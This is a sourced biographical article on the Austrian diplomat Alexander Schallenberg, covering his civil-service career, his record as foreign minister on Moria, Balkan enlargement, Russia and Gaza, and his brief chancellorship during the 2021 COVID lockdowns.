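# Alexander Schallenberg: Austrian diplomat, foreign minister and chancellor

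## What training and posts took Schallenberg to the top of the foreign ministry?

Alexander Schallenberg, born in Bern on 20 June 1969, is an Austrian lawyer, career diplomat and politician. He spent twenty-two years as an official before becoming foreign minister on 3 June 2019. His CV for those years lists no elected office, and he only joined the Austrian People's Party (ÖVP), the centre-right party of every foreign minister he had worked closely with, in 2020. He was foreign minister until 3 March 2025, except for eight weeks from 11 October to 6 December 2021, when he was chancellor, Austria's head of government. He was also acting chancellor from 10 January 2025 until he left the foreign ministry.

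### How an official can become a minister

A career like this would be odd in many parliamentary systems. It is unusual in Austria too, but it needs no special arrangement there because neither the chancellor nor the ministers need a seat in parliament. The directly elected president appoints the chancellor and, on the chancellor's proposal, the ministers. They do need the tolerance of the Nationalrat, the directly elected lower house, because a majority there can vote out a single minister or the whole government. No party has won a majority of its seats since 1979, so a chancellor normally leads a coalition, and the partners share out the ministries before the president appoints anyone.

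Parties mostly give those ministries to their own politicians, but they can also nominate outsiders. Schallenberg's predecessor, Karin Kneissl, was a former diplomat whom the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) nominated in 2017. In remarks published by the Austrian Parliament, she said she had joined the government as an independent specialist. Sebastian Kurz, then foreign minister and soon to be chancellor, had asked her that summer to join his list of candidates, but she had refused because she wanted no party role. Schallenberg also entered government as an outsider, but he had much closer ties to one party's leadership.

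When a chancellor leaves and no new government is ready, the president asks someone to serve as acting chancellor. According to the Austrian Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellor Alexander Schallenberg*, his January 2025 appointment covered "the continuation of the administration of the Federal Chancellery" and the chairmanship of the interim government. In his statement to parliament twelve days later, *Regierungserklärung Bundeskanzler Alexander Schallenberg*, Schallenberg (2025) modestly described the job as carrying on official business with a steady hand and seeing to an orderly handover.

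Schallenberg worked in a minister's cabinet before he became a section head. In Austria, a minister's cabinet is a small personal staff of advisers and spokesmen, separate from the cabinet of ministers. The minister listens to cabinet staff, but they have very little formal authority. The rest of the ministry is divided into sections, large departments under career officials. A section head ranks near the top of the civil service and has formal authority, but may go weeks without seeing the minister.

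### Law, Bruges and Brussels

Schallenberg grew up in India, Spain and France, where his father, Wolfgang, served as ambassador. Wolfgang later became secretary-general of the foreign ministry, its most senior official. According to *The Foreign Minister*, Schallenberg's official CV as minister, he studied law from 1989 to 1994 at the University of Vienna and at Paris II Panthéon-Assas. *Mag. Alexander Schallenberg*, a fuller and better dated CV from the organisers of the European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in the Tyrol, also lists a 1995 research assistantship at the Institut Français des Relations Internationales, a foreign policy institute in Paris. He then took a postgraduate degree in European law (1995–1996) at the College of Europe in Bruges, which prepares graduates for careers in and around EU institutions.

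Austria joined the EU on 1 January 1995, and its ministries suddenly needed people who understood EU directives and how votes in Brussels worked. Schallenberg entered the diplomatic service in 1997 and did most of his training in the foreign ministry's section for EU affairs. By 1999 he headed a unit there responsible for general questions of EU integration.

In 2000 he took up his first posting abroad, at Austria's Permanent Representation in Brussels, which is in effect the country's embassy to the EU. The official CV gives his job there as "EU legal expert", while IVECF's *H.E. Mr. Alexander Schallenberg*, a speaker's biography from an energy and climate forum in Vienna, gives it as "EU legal advisor". European Forum Alpbach has the most exact description, listing him as head of the legal affairs department from 2000 to 2005.

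A permanent representation spends most of its time negotiating draft laws. The European Commission proposes a text, national officials go through it article by article in working groups, the member states' ambassadors settle what the working groups could not, and ministers take the formal decision. The legal adviser supports the Austrian negotiators at each stage. One of the first tasks is to check the legal basis, the treaty article on which the Commission rests its proposal, because it determines the voting rule. If the article requires unanimity, Austria has a veto; if it requires only a qualified majority, Austria can be outvoted unless it finds allies. The adviser also looks for conflicts between the draft and existing EU or Austrian law, negotiates wording with the lawyers of the Council (the body in which the member states' ministers meet), and advises the ambassador when the treaties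 are up for revision.

Those five years brought plenty of that last kind of work. In 2000 the other fourteen EU member states froze bilateral contacts with the Austrian government because the FPÖ had entered it. The Treaty of Nice, the accession of ten new members and the draft constitutional treaty followed. His published CVs do not show whether he worked on any of these. The post does show that the ministry was training him as a specialist in EU law and procedure, with no background in security policy or disarmament.

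### Eight years beside the minister

In December 2005 Schallenberg returned to Vienna as spokesman for the foreign minister, Ursula Plassnik, who was also a graduate of the College of Europe. (The date is from his official CV; press portraits tend to give 2006.) Austria took over the rotating presidency of the EU Council in January 2006, so for six months Plassnik would speak for more than her own country. Schallenberg had just spent five years in Brussels, which made him an obvious choice, although no source gives this as the reason.

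He stayed in the job when Michael Spindelegger succeeded Plassnik in 2008. European Forum Alpbach lists him from 2009 as head of a staff unit coordinating the ministry's communication and public diplomacy, its efforts to reach foreign publics as well as governments. From 2011, when Spindelegger was also vice-chancellor, Schallenberg was deputy head of his cabinet.

According to an October 2021 portrait by the Czech broadcaster CNN Prima News, Plassnik was a demanding boss, and Schallenberg had to deal with domestic political troubles as well as foreign ones under her. For Spindelegger he organised trips to Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan. His work as a spokesman therefore gave him some experience of domestic politics, including ministers' party quarrels, although he is often seen as knowing only diplomacy. Patrick Moreau, a political scientist who studies Austria, credited him with an "ability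 to communicate with the media" in The Local's *Austria's new leader sworn in amid corruption scandal* (2021), a skill he probably developed in part during eight years of taking journalists' calls.

In June 2013, Judith Schwentner, a Green member of the Nationalrat, wrote in a parliamentary question to the foreign minister, *Neubesetzung der Leitung der Sektion VII* (Schwentner, 2013), that Spindelegger had just announced Schallenberg as head of Section VII, which handles development cooperation. None of Schallenberg's later CVs lists this post. The one published by European Forum Alpbach goes from Spindelegger's cabinet, ending in 2013, to a different job under a different minister in 2014. Either the appointment fell through or it was so short that he later left it out.

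A second plan, for Schallenberg to become ambassador in Delhi in 2014, also fell through. CNN Prima News reported that Kurz, who had taken over the ministry in December 2013, persuaded him to stay rather than move to the city, where he had lived as a child. In a later answer to a parliamentary question, published by the Austrian Parliament, the foreign ministry listed New Delhi among four embassies where, since 2013, the needs of the service had delayed the arrival of a new head of mission. The ministry did not name any diplomats, so its answer is consistent with the report but does not confirm it.

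Schallenberg never went to India, so he became a minister without having run an embassy. His CV lists only one foreign posting, in Brussels. He spent the rest of his career in Vienna, mostly in jobs close to a minister.

### Planning, Europe and the Chancellery

He stayed to head a new unit for strategic foreign policy planning. Some accounts date the post to 2013, and the official CV gives no year. European Forum Alpbach's dates of 2014 to 2016 are likelier, since Kurz took office only in mid-December 2013. The Local's *Who is Alexander Schallenberg, Austria's new leader?* mistakenly puts the post after the 2019 election. Many foreign ministries have such units, which work outside the regional desks and are meant to think further ahead than the next visit or summit. Their influence depends largely on whether the minister reads what they write. Schallenberg's unit reported directly to Kurz.

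In 2016, at forty-six or forty-seven, Schallenberg became head of the ministry's section for Europe. It was his first senior line post, and it returned him to the field he had trained for. Kurz became chancellor in December 2017, in coalition with the FPÖ, and his government moved the coordination of EU policy from the foreign ministry to the Chancellery. Schallenberg ran the Chancellery section responsible for this work from March 2018. Coordination means getting the finance, interior, agriculture and other ministries to agree on one Austrian position before anyone speaks for the country in Brussels. This was more important than usual in 2018 because Austria held the Council presidency again in the second half of the year.

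Schallenberg's last post before he became foreign minister was in the chancellor's own department, not the foreign ministry. There he handled a large share of the ministry's most important business while Kneissl was minister.

### Was he Kurz's mentor?

Many accounts of both men say that Schallenberg taught Kurz foreign policy. The best-known source is a portrait by Christoph B. Schiltz in the German daily *Die Welt* of 12 October 2021, the day after Schallenberg became chancellor, headlined "Der Lehrmeister übernimmt" (roughly, "The teacher takes over"). On this view, Kurz knew little about foreign affairs when he came to the ministry, relied on an experienced official, and promoted him in return. The *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* used a weaker word in its headline that week, *Kurz-Vertrauter*, a confidant of Kurz. The Austrian daily *Kleine Zeitung* had used the same word in May 2019, when Schallenberg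 was first mentioned as a possible minister.

The circumstances make it plausible that Schallenberg taught Kurz something about the job. In December 2013 Kurz was twenty-seven and, according to CNN Prima News, the youngest foreign minister in Austrian history. Schallenberg was forty-four, had sixteen years in the service, and had already watched two ministers do the job from close up. Kurz kept him in Vienna rather than letting him go to Delhi, and gave him a unit with direct access. This is good evidence that Kurz wanted his advice, but weaker evidence that he took it or that it changed any policy.

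Moreau, by contrast, told The Local in 2021 that Schallenberg "owes the most important part of his career" to Kurz, and that the two shared political positions, including opposition to immigration. The dates partly support him, since Schallenberg's posts in the planning unit, the Europe section and the Chancellery all came while Kurz was foreign minister or chancellor. *Scandal-hit Austria* (2021), from the German international broadcaster DW, calls Kurz his "former boss", which is accurate for most of the period up to 2019.

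But according to the Schwentner question, Spindelegger had already picked Schallenberg to head a section six months before Kurz arrived. Schallenberg had also been deputy head of a vice-chancellor's cabinet, and an embassy was in view after the section, so he would have had a senior career under almost any minister. Kurz can take credit for directing that career towards the centre of government instead of an embassy, which is a real contribution but a smaller one than Moreau's "owes his career" suggests.

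The two men's own statements do not settle much. The Local reports that Kurz told *Der Spiegel* in 2007 that Schallenberg was one of the most talented ministers he had ever known. The year must be wrong, because Kurz turned twenty-one in 2007 and had no ministers to compare, and Schallenberg was a press spokesman. Even 2017, the obvious correction, is too early for Schallenberg to have been a minister. Kurz may well have praised him in similar words, but the remark does not help date the relationship or show who guided whom. Schallenberg never calls himself anyone's mentor in the portraits by The Local, DW and CNN Prima News. CNN Prima News reports him saying only that foreign policy is his world and that the Middle East conflict, Iran and Africa particularly fascinate him.

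Schallenberg seems to have been a valued adviser to Kurz, then a very young minister, and his advice probably counted for most in the first year or two. After that, he seems to have been a trusted subordinate whose promotions depended on Kurz, so "mentor" fits the early period much better than the later one. Their closeness helped him in 2019, when Kurz's first government collapsed and a cabinet of experts replaced it. CNN Prima News says Schallenberg became foreign minister partly for his expertise and partly as a link to the People's Party, which he had not yet joined.

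## What did he do as foreign minister between 2019 and 2025?

### A minister for the interim

A secretly filmed video released in May 2019 showed Heinz-Christian Strache, vice-chancellor and leader of the FPÖ, discussing fixing state contracts with a woman posing as a Russian oligarch's niece. According to Yeni Şafak's *Still reeling from scandal, Austria swears in provisional government*, Kurz ended the coalition and forced out the FPÖ interior minister, and the other FPÖ ministers quit. The FPÖ retaliated by backing a Social Democratic (SPÖ) no-confidence motion, which brought down the whole government. President Alexander Van der Bellen then asked Brigitte Bierlein, the president of the Constitutional Court, to lead a cabinet of career civil servants until an autumn election.

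No minister in Bierlein's cabinet represented a party, but many owed their careers to one, and the cabinet was neutral mostly in that these loyalties roughly balanced. Yeni Şafak noted that Schallenberg had been on the ÖVP team that negotiated the 2017 coalition with the FPÖ. The new vice-chancellor, Clemens Jabloner, had worked in the Chancellery under SPÖ-led governments.

Schallenberg took office on 3 June 2019 with an unusually large portfolio. Besides foreign affairs and integration, he held the Chancellery's responsibilities for the EU, the arts, culture and media, which put him in political charge of the EU coordination section he had been running as an official. In his first speech to the Nationalrat, on 12 June, Schallenberg (2019) said the job had come to him very unexpectedly and was entrusted to him temporarily. He promised months of dialogue without great reforms. He also said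 the ministry would continue its "strategic partnerships" with China, Russia and the United States, a phrase that was routine in 2019 but would have been impossible three years later.

Schallenberg's temporary appointment lasted because Kurz won the election and kept him. In January 2020 he was the only minister to move from the interim cabinet into the new coalition of ÖVP and Greens, according to The Financial Express' *Austria's new coalition govt sworn in*. But he stayed "with considerably less power", as Vindobona's *Alexander Schallenberg Remains Foreign Minister* (2020) put it. Karoline Edtstadler took over EU affairs and Susanne Raab integration, both in the Chancellery, and culture went to the Greens. The Momentum Institut (2020), a left-leaning think tank in Vienna, judged that he had little room for manoeuvre, but added that Austrians tend to like their foreign ministers, who can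 keep out of coalition quarrels.

Schallenberg's eight weeks as chancellor ended in December 2021. His successor, Karl Nehammer, began his term with a reshuffle that made Schallenberg foreign minister again, according to Euronews' *Karl Nehammer sworn in as Austria's third chancellor in two months* (2021).

### The children of Moria

A fire destroyed Moria, a refugee camp on the Greek island of Lesbos, on the night of 8 to 9 September 2020 and left thousands of people without shelter. Germany, France and several other countries offered to take in a total of about 400 children and young people, while Austria offered tents and blankets.

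Schallenberg defended this on ZIB 2, the late evening news of the public broadcaster ORF. He complained that whenever something happened, there was a "Geschrei nach Verteilung", roughly a clamour for redistribution. He said Europe should not send false signals or fall back into the debate of 2015 and 2016, when large numbers of asylum seekers had reached Austria and Germany. The political scientist Sieglinde Rosenberger (2021), in *Umstrittene Relocation aus Moria*, dates the interview to 10 September, but a diary entry in The Last Europeans' *An Aura of Ghosts* (2020) implies it took place the evening before. The diarist thought he was confirming that the misery on the islands served as a deterrent. That reading is hostile, but it follows fairly directly from his argument about signals, since if better treatment attracts people, worse treatment must keep some of them away.

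The word *Geschrei* did him more harm than the policy. Beate Meinl-Reisinger (2020), leader of the liberal NEOS and in 2025 his successor as foreign minister, told the Nationalrat that dismissing other people's views in this way was cynical and enormously arrogant. She also quoted Horst Seehofer, Germany's conservative interior minister, who was disappointed that Austria would not help with a manageable number of people. This was a better argument than her criticism of his tone, because Seehofer clearly did not favour open borders.

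NEOS and the SPÖ proposed motions for Austria to take in just 100 children in particular need. The ÖVP, the FPÖ and the Greens voted them down, although the Greens also wanted to admit about that many people. Ewa Ernst-Dziedzic (2020), a Green member, said that Austria should admit people from Moria but that parliament had no majority for it. She was right about the majority, since the SPÖ, the Greens and NEOS together held 81 of 183 seats.

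Schallenberg explained his position at more length on 30 November, in a written answer to the NEOS member Stephanie Krisper. Schallenberg (2020) wrote that Austria would not take part in anything that created "pull factors" from which smugglers profited. He said it had given €3 million that year through the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and had sent tents for 2,000 people while others were still debating. He added that over five years it had taken in more than twice as many refugees per head as the EU average. He placed Austria in the "European mainstream" because most member states were not taking unaccompanied minors from Moria either. He also insisted that neither the European Commission nor his Greek colleague had raised the admission of minors with him. Krisper had pointed out that Angela Merkel reported such a Greek request to Germany on the same day.

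Schallenberg's strongest argument is the number of refugees per head. Austria had done more than most countries, and a government may reasonably say so when others ask for more. His argument about the pull factor is weaker. Krisper had asked for the factual basis of the decision, and he gave none; it is hard to see how taking 100 children chosen by the Austrian state would have affected the smugglers' business very much. His claim about the mainstream was true but flattering. In a second answer, in March 2021, Schallenberg (2021) counted 15 member states on Austria's side and 11 that had pledged to take children, including Germany and France with 150 each. The questioners had also asked if he would still speak of *Geschrei*. He did not address the word and wrote that accusing Austria of a lack of solidarity did not match reality.

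According to Rosenberger, the supplies Austria promised as an alternative to admitting people from the camp were still in storage in Athens in early October, and the shelters reached the camp only at the end of November. In March 2021 Schallenberg wrote that most of the goods were on Lesbos and that UNHCR decided when to use them. A later Austrian parliamentary question cites ORF research that only 25 of the tents were standing and that the heaters were useless because the camp had no electricity. Schallenberg again referred critics to UNHCR. The agency replied that it had never received any goods from the Austrian government, which had dealt directly with Greece, and the ministry corrected Schallenberg on Twitter.

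The government announced a day centre for 500 children on Lesbos shortly before Christmas 2020, but by Rosenberger's chronology this project had also failed by 21 March 2021. Five days later, Schallenberg still listed it among Austria's recent help in his written answer. SOS-Kinderdorf, the children's charity that was to run the centre, offered to look after 50 to 100 of the children in Austria instead, but the foreign ministry refused. That September, Ärzte ohne Grenzen (2021), the Austrian branch of Doctors Without Borders, reminded Schallenberg and three colleagues in an open letter that it had asked them a year earlier to support an evacuation.

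Rosenberger attributes the refusal to the ÖVP's wish to keep the FPÖ supporters it had won over with a hard line. This explanation fits Kurz, who repeated the refusal in parliament on 23 September, better than it fits Schallenberg, who had never stood for election. Schallenberg was partly acting as a spokesman, and he referred several of Krisper's questions to the interior and EU ministers, but he chose the word *Geschrei* himself.

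### The Balkans before Ukraine?

Schallenberg wanted the EU to do more on enlargement, and sooner. Six Western Balkan countries (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia) have been waiting since 2003, when the EU offered them the prospect of membership. In 2022 he worried that Ukraine, which applied days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February, would overtake them.

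He put this badly at first. On 23 April 2022 he told a conference that the EU should not make Ukraine a candidate at its June summit, according to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster. He said the EU needed models other than full membership and Ukraine should get "a different way" to connect with Europe, McLaren-Kennedy (2022) reported in *Ukraine's hopes of joining EU dented*, citing the Austrian paper *Heute*. Fox News understood him to mean that Ukraine should not, in principle, join even later. Two months into the war, many people in Kyiv understood him the same way. In a statement carried by Interfax's *Kyiv disappointed with Austrian FM's remarks that Ukraine shouldn't be offered EU*, Oleh Nikolenko, the Ukrainian foreign ministry's spokesman, called the remarks "strategically short-sighted" and said they ignored the large majorities in the EU's founding states that supported Ukrainian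 membership.

About a month later Austria circulated a non-paper, an informal text that governments use to test an idea without committing to it. MIA's *Austrian non-paper urges EU to 'gradually integrate' Western Balkans* (2022) reports its argument that the existing process had produced frustration and that the war could spread instability to the region. Under the ordinary procedure, a candidate adopts EU law chapter by chapter over many years and gets most of the benefits at the end, if every member state agrees. Austria proposed granting some of the benefits during the process. Albanian Daily News' *Austria Proposes Gradual EU Integration of WB Countries* mentions access to the common market, including free movement of goods.

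This makes the April remarks look more like a clumsy first version of a general theory than hostility to Ukraine. In a podcast interview reported in MIA's *Schallenberg*, he said that Ukraine and Moldova belonged in the "European family", but that a fast track for Ukraine alone would be a "geostrategic disaster". He wanted the EU to stop its "binary thinking" about membership. Early market access without full membership is a gain for Montenegro, which has been a candidate for over a decade. But it looks like a substitute for membership to Ukraine, which is at war and has just been told it may not become a candidate in June.

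The other governments did not follow him on Ukraine. The European Council unanimously made it a candidate that June, with Austria's vote, and accession talks opened two years later. He had more success with the Balkans. He founded a group of ministers, the "Friends of the Western Balkans", which called for "gradual and accelerated" integration in the Göttweig Declaration of June 2023 (University of Vienna, *"Friends of the Western Balkans" Call for Concrete Steps towards the Integration*, 2023). In *EU integration for the Western Balkans is vital*, he and his Slovenian and Croatian colleagues, Fajon and Radman, suggested inviting Balkan ministers more often to the EU's Foreign Affairs Council and opening up fields such as education, science and transport. In September 2023 he and Edtstadler sent round an action plan, which Agence Europe expected leaders to discuss at their October meeting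 in Granada (*Austria proposes an action plan to define concrete steps to advance gradual*).

The idea remained under discussion after he left office. At a meeting of the Friends in May 2026, Austria and four other states proposed opening the single market to the region sector by sector, according to CeSPI's *Enlargement*. The same month, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, suggested an associate membership for Ukraine. According to Clingendael's *Challenge accepted* (2026), Kyiv rejected it for much the same reason as in 2022, fearing that the status would make full membership harder to get. In a letter quoted in bne IntelliNews' *The EU's enlargement dilemma*, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy wrote that it would be unfair for Ukraine to be inside the EU but "voiceless". Schallenberg supported the idea before bigger countries took it up, but nobody has yet answered Ukraine's objection.

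### Russia and the limits of neutrality

Austria has been neutral since 1955. Its constitution rules out military alliances and foreign bases, but leaves open how far the country may take sides in other ways. Schallenberg said after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that Austria was "militarily neutral, but not politically", and he called neutrality and EU membership "compatible".

Austria voted for EU sanctions on Russia but sent Ukraine no weapons. EU sanctions need unanimity, so Austria could have blocked any package, but it blocked none. When the EU began to finance arms for Ukraine, Austria used constructive abstention, which allows a member state to let a decision pass without having to carry it out. It sent helmets, protective vests and fuel instead. It also opposed an embargo on Russian gas, which made up around four-fifths of its gas imports before the war.

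The formula faced its hardest test in December 2023. Ukraine had put Raiffeisen Bank International, an Austrian bank with a large and profitable Russian business, on a public list of "sponsors of war". Diplomats in Brussels said Austria was withholding approval of the twelfth sanctions package over the listing. Ukraine suspended the listing, and the package passed within days. Austria could defend its companies without being neutral about the war, but here it used its vote on sanctions to do so.

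Schallenberg also wanted to keep some contact with Moscow, which drew sharper criticism. Nehammer visited Vladimir Putin on 11 April 2022, the first EU leader to do so since the invasion. He called the talks "direct, open and tough" and left with "no optimistic impression", according to Fox News. In February 2023 Austria gave visas to Russian members of parliament under EU sanctions so that they could attend a parliamentary assembly meeting in Vienna of the OSCE, the security organisation to which Russia, Ukraine and the Western states all belong. Delegates from twenty countries had asked it not to. The ministry replied that Austria, as the organisation's host, had a legal duty to let them in, and Schallenberg defended the OSCE as one of the few places where both sides still met. The legal argument is sound, but the diplomatic case is harder to judge, since neither the visit to Putin nor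 the Vienna meeting brought any visible result and any benefit from such contact may only appear later.

### Israel, Gaza and €19 million

Two days after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Schallenberg told ORF radio that Austria would put all its development payments to the Palestinian areas, about €19 million, "on ice for the time being". He said the terror was so horrific that one could not go back to business as usual. Austria would review every project and consult its partners, he added. The Jerusalem Post observed that he drew no distinction between Gaza, which Hamas ruled, and the West Bank under the rival Palestinian Authority.

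Other donors were more careful. Germany also put its development aid under review but kept paying for humanitarian help through the UN and international charities, Medicine Hat News reported. Olivér Várhelyi, the EU commissioner for neighbouring countries, announced on the same Monday that he was suspending €691 million in aid, and EU policy "fell into disarray", according to DW's *Why EU won't suspend aid to Palestinians after Hamas attacks* (2023). The EU decided to review its aid without stopping it.

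Austria lifted its freeze on 7 December. LBCI's *Austria ends its suspension of aid to Palestinians* (2023) reported that the ministry had examined nine projects worth €17.5 million and found no sign that anyone had misused the money to finance or promote terrorism. During the two months of the review, the war had made the need for aid much greater. The ministry could have checked the projects without stopping the payments first, though Schallenberg could answer that he had only announced a pause and that taxpayers were entitled to the check. In January 2024 Austria froze its funding for UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, after Israel accused a dozen of the agency's staff of taking part in the attack. It resumed payment in May.

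At the United Nations, Austria took Israel's side more firmly than almost any other EU member. On 27 October 2023 it voted against a General Assembly resolution for a humanitarian truce, as did Croatia, the Czech Republic and Hungary. On 12 December, when 153 states voted to demand a ceasefire, Austria and the Czech Republic were the only EU members to vote no. Austria's main objection was that neither text named Hamas. Before the December vote it proposed an amendment stating that Hamas and other groups held the hostages, but the amendment fell short of the required two-thirds majority. The objection was fair, although most EU governments that shared it abstained or voted yes. The vote also followed several years in which the ÖVP had been among the most pro-Israel governing parties in the EU, according to Oman Observer's *EU, Germany, Austria suspend bilateral aid to Palestinians*.

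### One method and its exceptions

Schallenberg usually looked for a middle position. He supported sending money to help refugees on Lesbos but not admitting them to Austria, giving Balkan countries access to parts of the single market before they joined the EU, and imposing sanctions on Russia without sending weapons to Ukraine. He could be inventive, above all on the Balkans, where he had the most freedom and worked longest on a project of his own. But on Israel he took a side at once, and suspended all aid to the Palestinians before he knew of anything wrong with it.

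His arguments were also less consistent than his method. Over Moria, he treated the European majority as proof that Austria was being reasonable, but he was not troubled by being almost alone in the EU in the December vote on Gaza. He wanted to help refugees where they were, but then stopped payments to people who could hardly have gone anywhere else. According to Vindobona's *Schallenberg* (2019), he told the UN in 2019 that "multilateralism à la carte" could not solve global problems, yet in 2021 he confirmed that Austria would stay out of the UN's migration compact, which Kurz's first government had rejected.

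## How did he twice become chancellor, and what has he done since?

Schallenberg became chancellor twice without running for the office, in October 2021 because prosecutors were investigating Kurz and in January 2025 because Nehammer had failed to form a coalition. In 2021 he had the full powers of the office and used them within eight weeks to lock down the country and announce compulsory vaccination, while in 2025 he served openly as a caretaker.

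### Kurz steps aside

On 6 October 2021, investigators for Austria's anti-corruption prosecutors searched the Chancellery, the finance ministry and the ÖVP's headquarters. The prosecutors suspected that in 2016, when Kurz was foreign minister and wanted to lead the party, his allies in the finance ministry began using public money to pay for opinion polls. The tabloid *Österreich* allegedly printed results that flattered him, while the ministry bought advertisements in the paper. Graphic News' *Österreich erhält neuen Bundeskanzler infographic* (2021) lists the suspected offences as bribery and breach of trust, which in Austria means knowingly misusing authority over someone else's money. Kurz denied any wrongdoing.

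The text messages in the prosecutors' file hurt Kurz at least as much as the suspicions did. Pamela Rendi-Wagner, the leader of the SPÖ, read from one of them in the Nationalrat on 12 October. She said that the chancellor and vice-chancellor of the time had wanted to invest more than €1 billion in childcare, and that Kurz had asked his ally in the finance ministry whether he could stop it (Austrian Parliament, 2021). Such a request is not a crime, but it targeted a plan backed by the vice-chancellor, who led Kurz's own party.

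The opposition planned a no-confidence motion and needed only a few votes from the Greens, the ÖVP's coalition partner, to pass it. The Greens told the ÖVP that Kurz was no longer fit for office and asked for a chancellor beyond reproach. The ÖVP's ministers had just declared that they would stay in government only under Kurz. On 9 October Kurz gave up the chancellorship but remained party leader and took over the party's group in parliament, although he did not yet have a seat there.

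The Greens had good reasons to accept this. They could not form a majority with the SPÖ and NEOS alone, so a government without the ÖVP would have needed the FPÖ under its hard-line leader, Herbert Kickl. In parliament, an ÖVP member mocked the idea as a four-party experiment whose only programme item was "Kurz muss weg" (Kurz must go). Vice-Chancellor Werner Kogler, the Greens' leader, focused on the budget, which the government was due to present the next day. He warned that without one, the state would start the new year on a provisional budget and some areas of spending could face something like a shutdown by spring. Sigrid Maurer, who led the Green parliamentary group, said her party wanted stability and wanted the allegations cleared up, with the courts handling the criminal side and a parliamentary inquiry the political side.

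Schallenberg said Kurz had asked him whether he was available, and that hesitation was not an option. The ÖVP gave little further explanation, but it probably chose him because he had more than two years' experience as a minister, was not a suspect, and had no following in the party with which to resist Kurz if Kurz wanted the job back. The analyst Thomas Hofer told AFP, in remarks carried by The Local, that "in Kurz's view, Schallenberg is a place holder". The Greens already knew they had differences with him. In August he had complained of their "derogatory tone" after Kogler accused the ÖVP of lacking humanity towards Afghan refugees, and he had described the coalition as "not a marriage of love".

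### The shadow chancellor

Schallenberg's first day went badly. He said he thought the prosecutors' accusations were false and that he would work very closely with Kurz. The Local's *What to expect next in Austrian politics after Kurz resignation* (2021) reports that he also promised to carry out Kurz's government programme.

Rendi-Wagner answered the next day that the reshuffle was a farce, that Kurz was still in control as "shadow chancellor", and that Schallenberg was chancellor by Kurz's grace. She told Schallenberg to part with every member of Kurz's staff under serious suspicion of corruption. During Schallenberg's speech, one FPÖ member called him a puppet, and another, Christian Hafenecker, shouted that he should enjoy his few weeks in office.

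Schallenberg had anticipated the charge and answered it before Rendi-Wagner spoke. In the speech published by the Austrian Parliament (2021), he said he would of course coordinate closely with the leader of his party, just as he would with the Greens. He said all governing parties worked this way and anything else would be absurd in a democracy, especially since Kurz had clearly won the last two elections.

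This is a correct account of how coalitions work, since a chancellor who ignored his own party would not last long. But Kurz, unlike most party leaders, was under investigation over whether he had used public money to get the job, and Schallenberg had no answer to that. Schallenberg's remark about the accusations was worse, because coming from a head of government it sounded like a verdict on an open case. August Wöginger, a senior ÖVP member of parliament, said much the same in the debate, according to the Austrian Parliament, but that is expected of a party politician. Kogler did better when he asked politicians to let the judiciary work and reminded them that Kurz was presumed innocent.

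It is harder to say whether Kurz governed through him. Schallenberg promised continuity in almost everything and kept most of Kurz's ministers, but on the pandemic he ended up doing the opposite of what Kurz had promised.

### Six weeks from "stable" to lockdown

Kurz had said in the summer of 2021 that the pandemic was over for the vaccinated. Schallenberg was more careful in his speech of 12 October, but he still called the situation stable and thought the main task was to persuade more people to get vaccinated. He visited the governor of Styria on 23 October, and Land Steiermark's *Bundeskanzler Schallenberg zu Gast bei Landeshauptmann Schützenhöfer* (2021) listed the worsening COVID situation as a special focus of their talks.

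The evening before, he and the nine state governors had agreed on a plan tied to the number of COVID patients in intensive care. At 500 patients, restaurants and similar places would no longer admit people with only a negative test. At 600, people who were neither vaccinated nor recently recovered would have to stay at home except for essential purposes. Schallenberg warned that the country was about to stumble into a pandemic of the unvaccinated.

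Infections rose faster than the plan allowed for, so the government brought both steps forward. On 5 November, with more than 9,000 new cases a day, it announced that from 8 November only vaccinated and recovered people could enter restaurants, hotels and hairdressers or use ski lifts. For the first four weeks, people with one dose could also get in with a PCR test. A few days later Schallenberg called the vaccination rate shamefully low. About 65 per cent of the population had completed the standard course, one of the lowest shares in western Europe.

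The lockdown for unvaccinated people aged twelve and over began on 15 November. It applied to about two million people in a country of nine million. They could go out for work, essential shopping, exercise and medical care, and the police made spot checks. Weekly infections had passed 800 per 100,000 inhabitants. Schallenberg still ruled out a lockdown for everyone, arguing that two-thirds of the population should not lose their freedom because the other third was hesitating.

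He held that position for less than a week. Upper Austria and Salzburg, whose hospitals were filling up fastest, decided on 18 November to lock down whether or not he agreed. The next day, after overnight talks with the governors at the Achensee, a lake in Tyrol, he announced a general lockdown from 22 November, for twenty days at most. The authorities counted almost 16,000 new infections that day, then a record, and the weekly rate was close to 1,000 per 100,000 people. He also announced that vaccination would be compulsory from 1 February 2022, which no other EU country had yet planned for its whole adult population. Schallenberg apologised to the vaccinated and said the government had not persuaded enough other people to get vaccinated.

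Nobody could have known by 19 November whether locking down only the unvaccinated had failed, because most of the infections counted that day had happened before the 15th. A fairer criticism is that the government wasted October. It based its plan on intensive-care beds, which fill up weeks after infections rise, and by the time it acted on the infections themselves, its milder options had little time left to work.

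The mandate was meant to make this the last lockdown. Kickl declared that Austria was now a dictatorship, and on 20 November about 40,000 people marched against the measures in Vienna. Schallenberg's argument for compulsion was reasonable in November. The vaccines greatly reduced the risk of severe illness from the Delta variant, months of persuasion had left a third of the country without full protection, and everyone was under lockdown as a result. But he promised the law before anyone had drafted it, and by the time it took effect, the Omicron variant had replaced Delta.

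The Nationalrat passed the vaccine mandate on 20 January 2022 by 137 votes to 33, and it came into force on 5 February for residents aged eighteen and over. By then the dominant variant was Omicron, which infected many vaccinated people and was usually milder, and this weakened the case for compulsory vaccination. The law provided for fines of up to €3,600 from mid-March, but the government suspended it as disproportionate on 9 March. In June the government announced that it would drop the mandate, and parliament repealed it in July without anyone having paid a fine. More people did get a first dose in November and December 2021, but the restrictions were also pushing people to get vaccinated, so it is hard to attribute much of the increase to the announcement of the mandate.

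### Why he resigned

Schallenberg was no longer chancellor when the mandate reached parliament. On 2 December 2021 Kurz announced that he was leaving politics altogether. A few hours later Schallenberg offered to resign, saying that the chancellor and the party leader should be the same person and that he had never wanted to lead the party. The ÖVP chose Nehammer for both jobs the next day, and he took office on 6 December.

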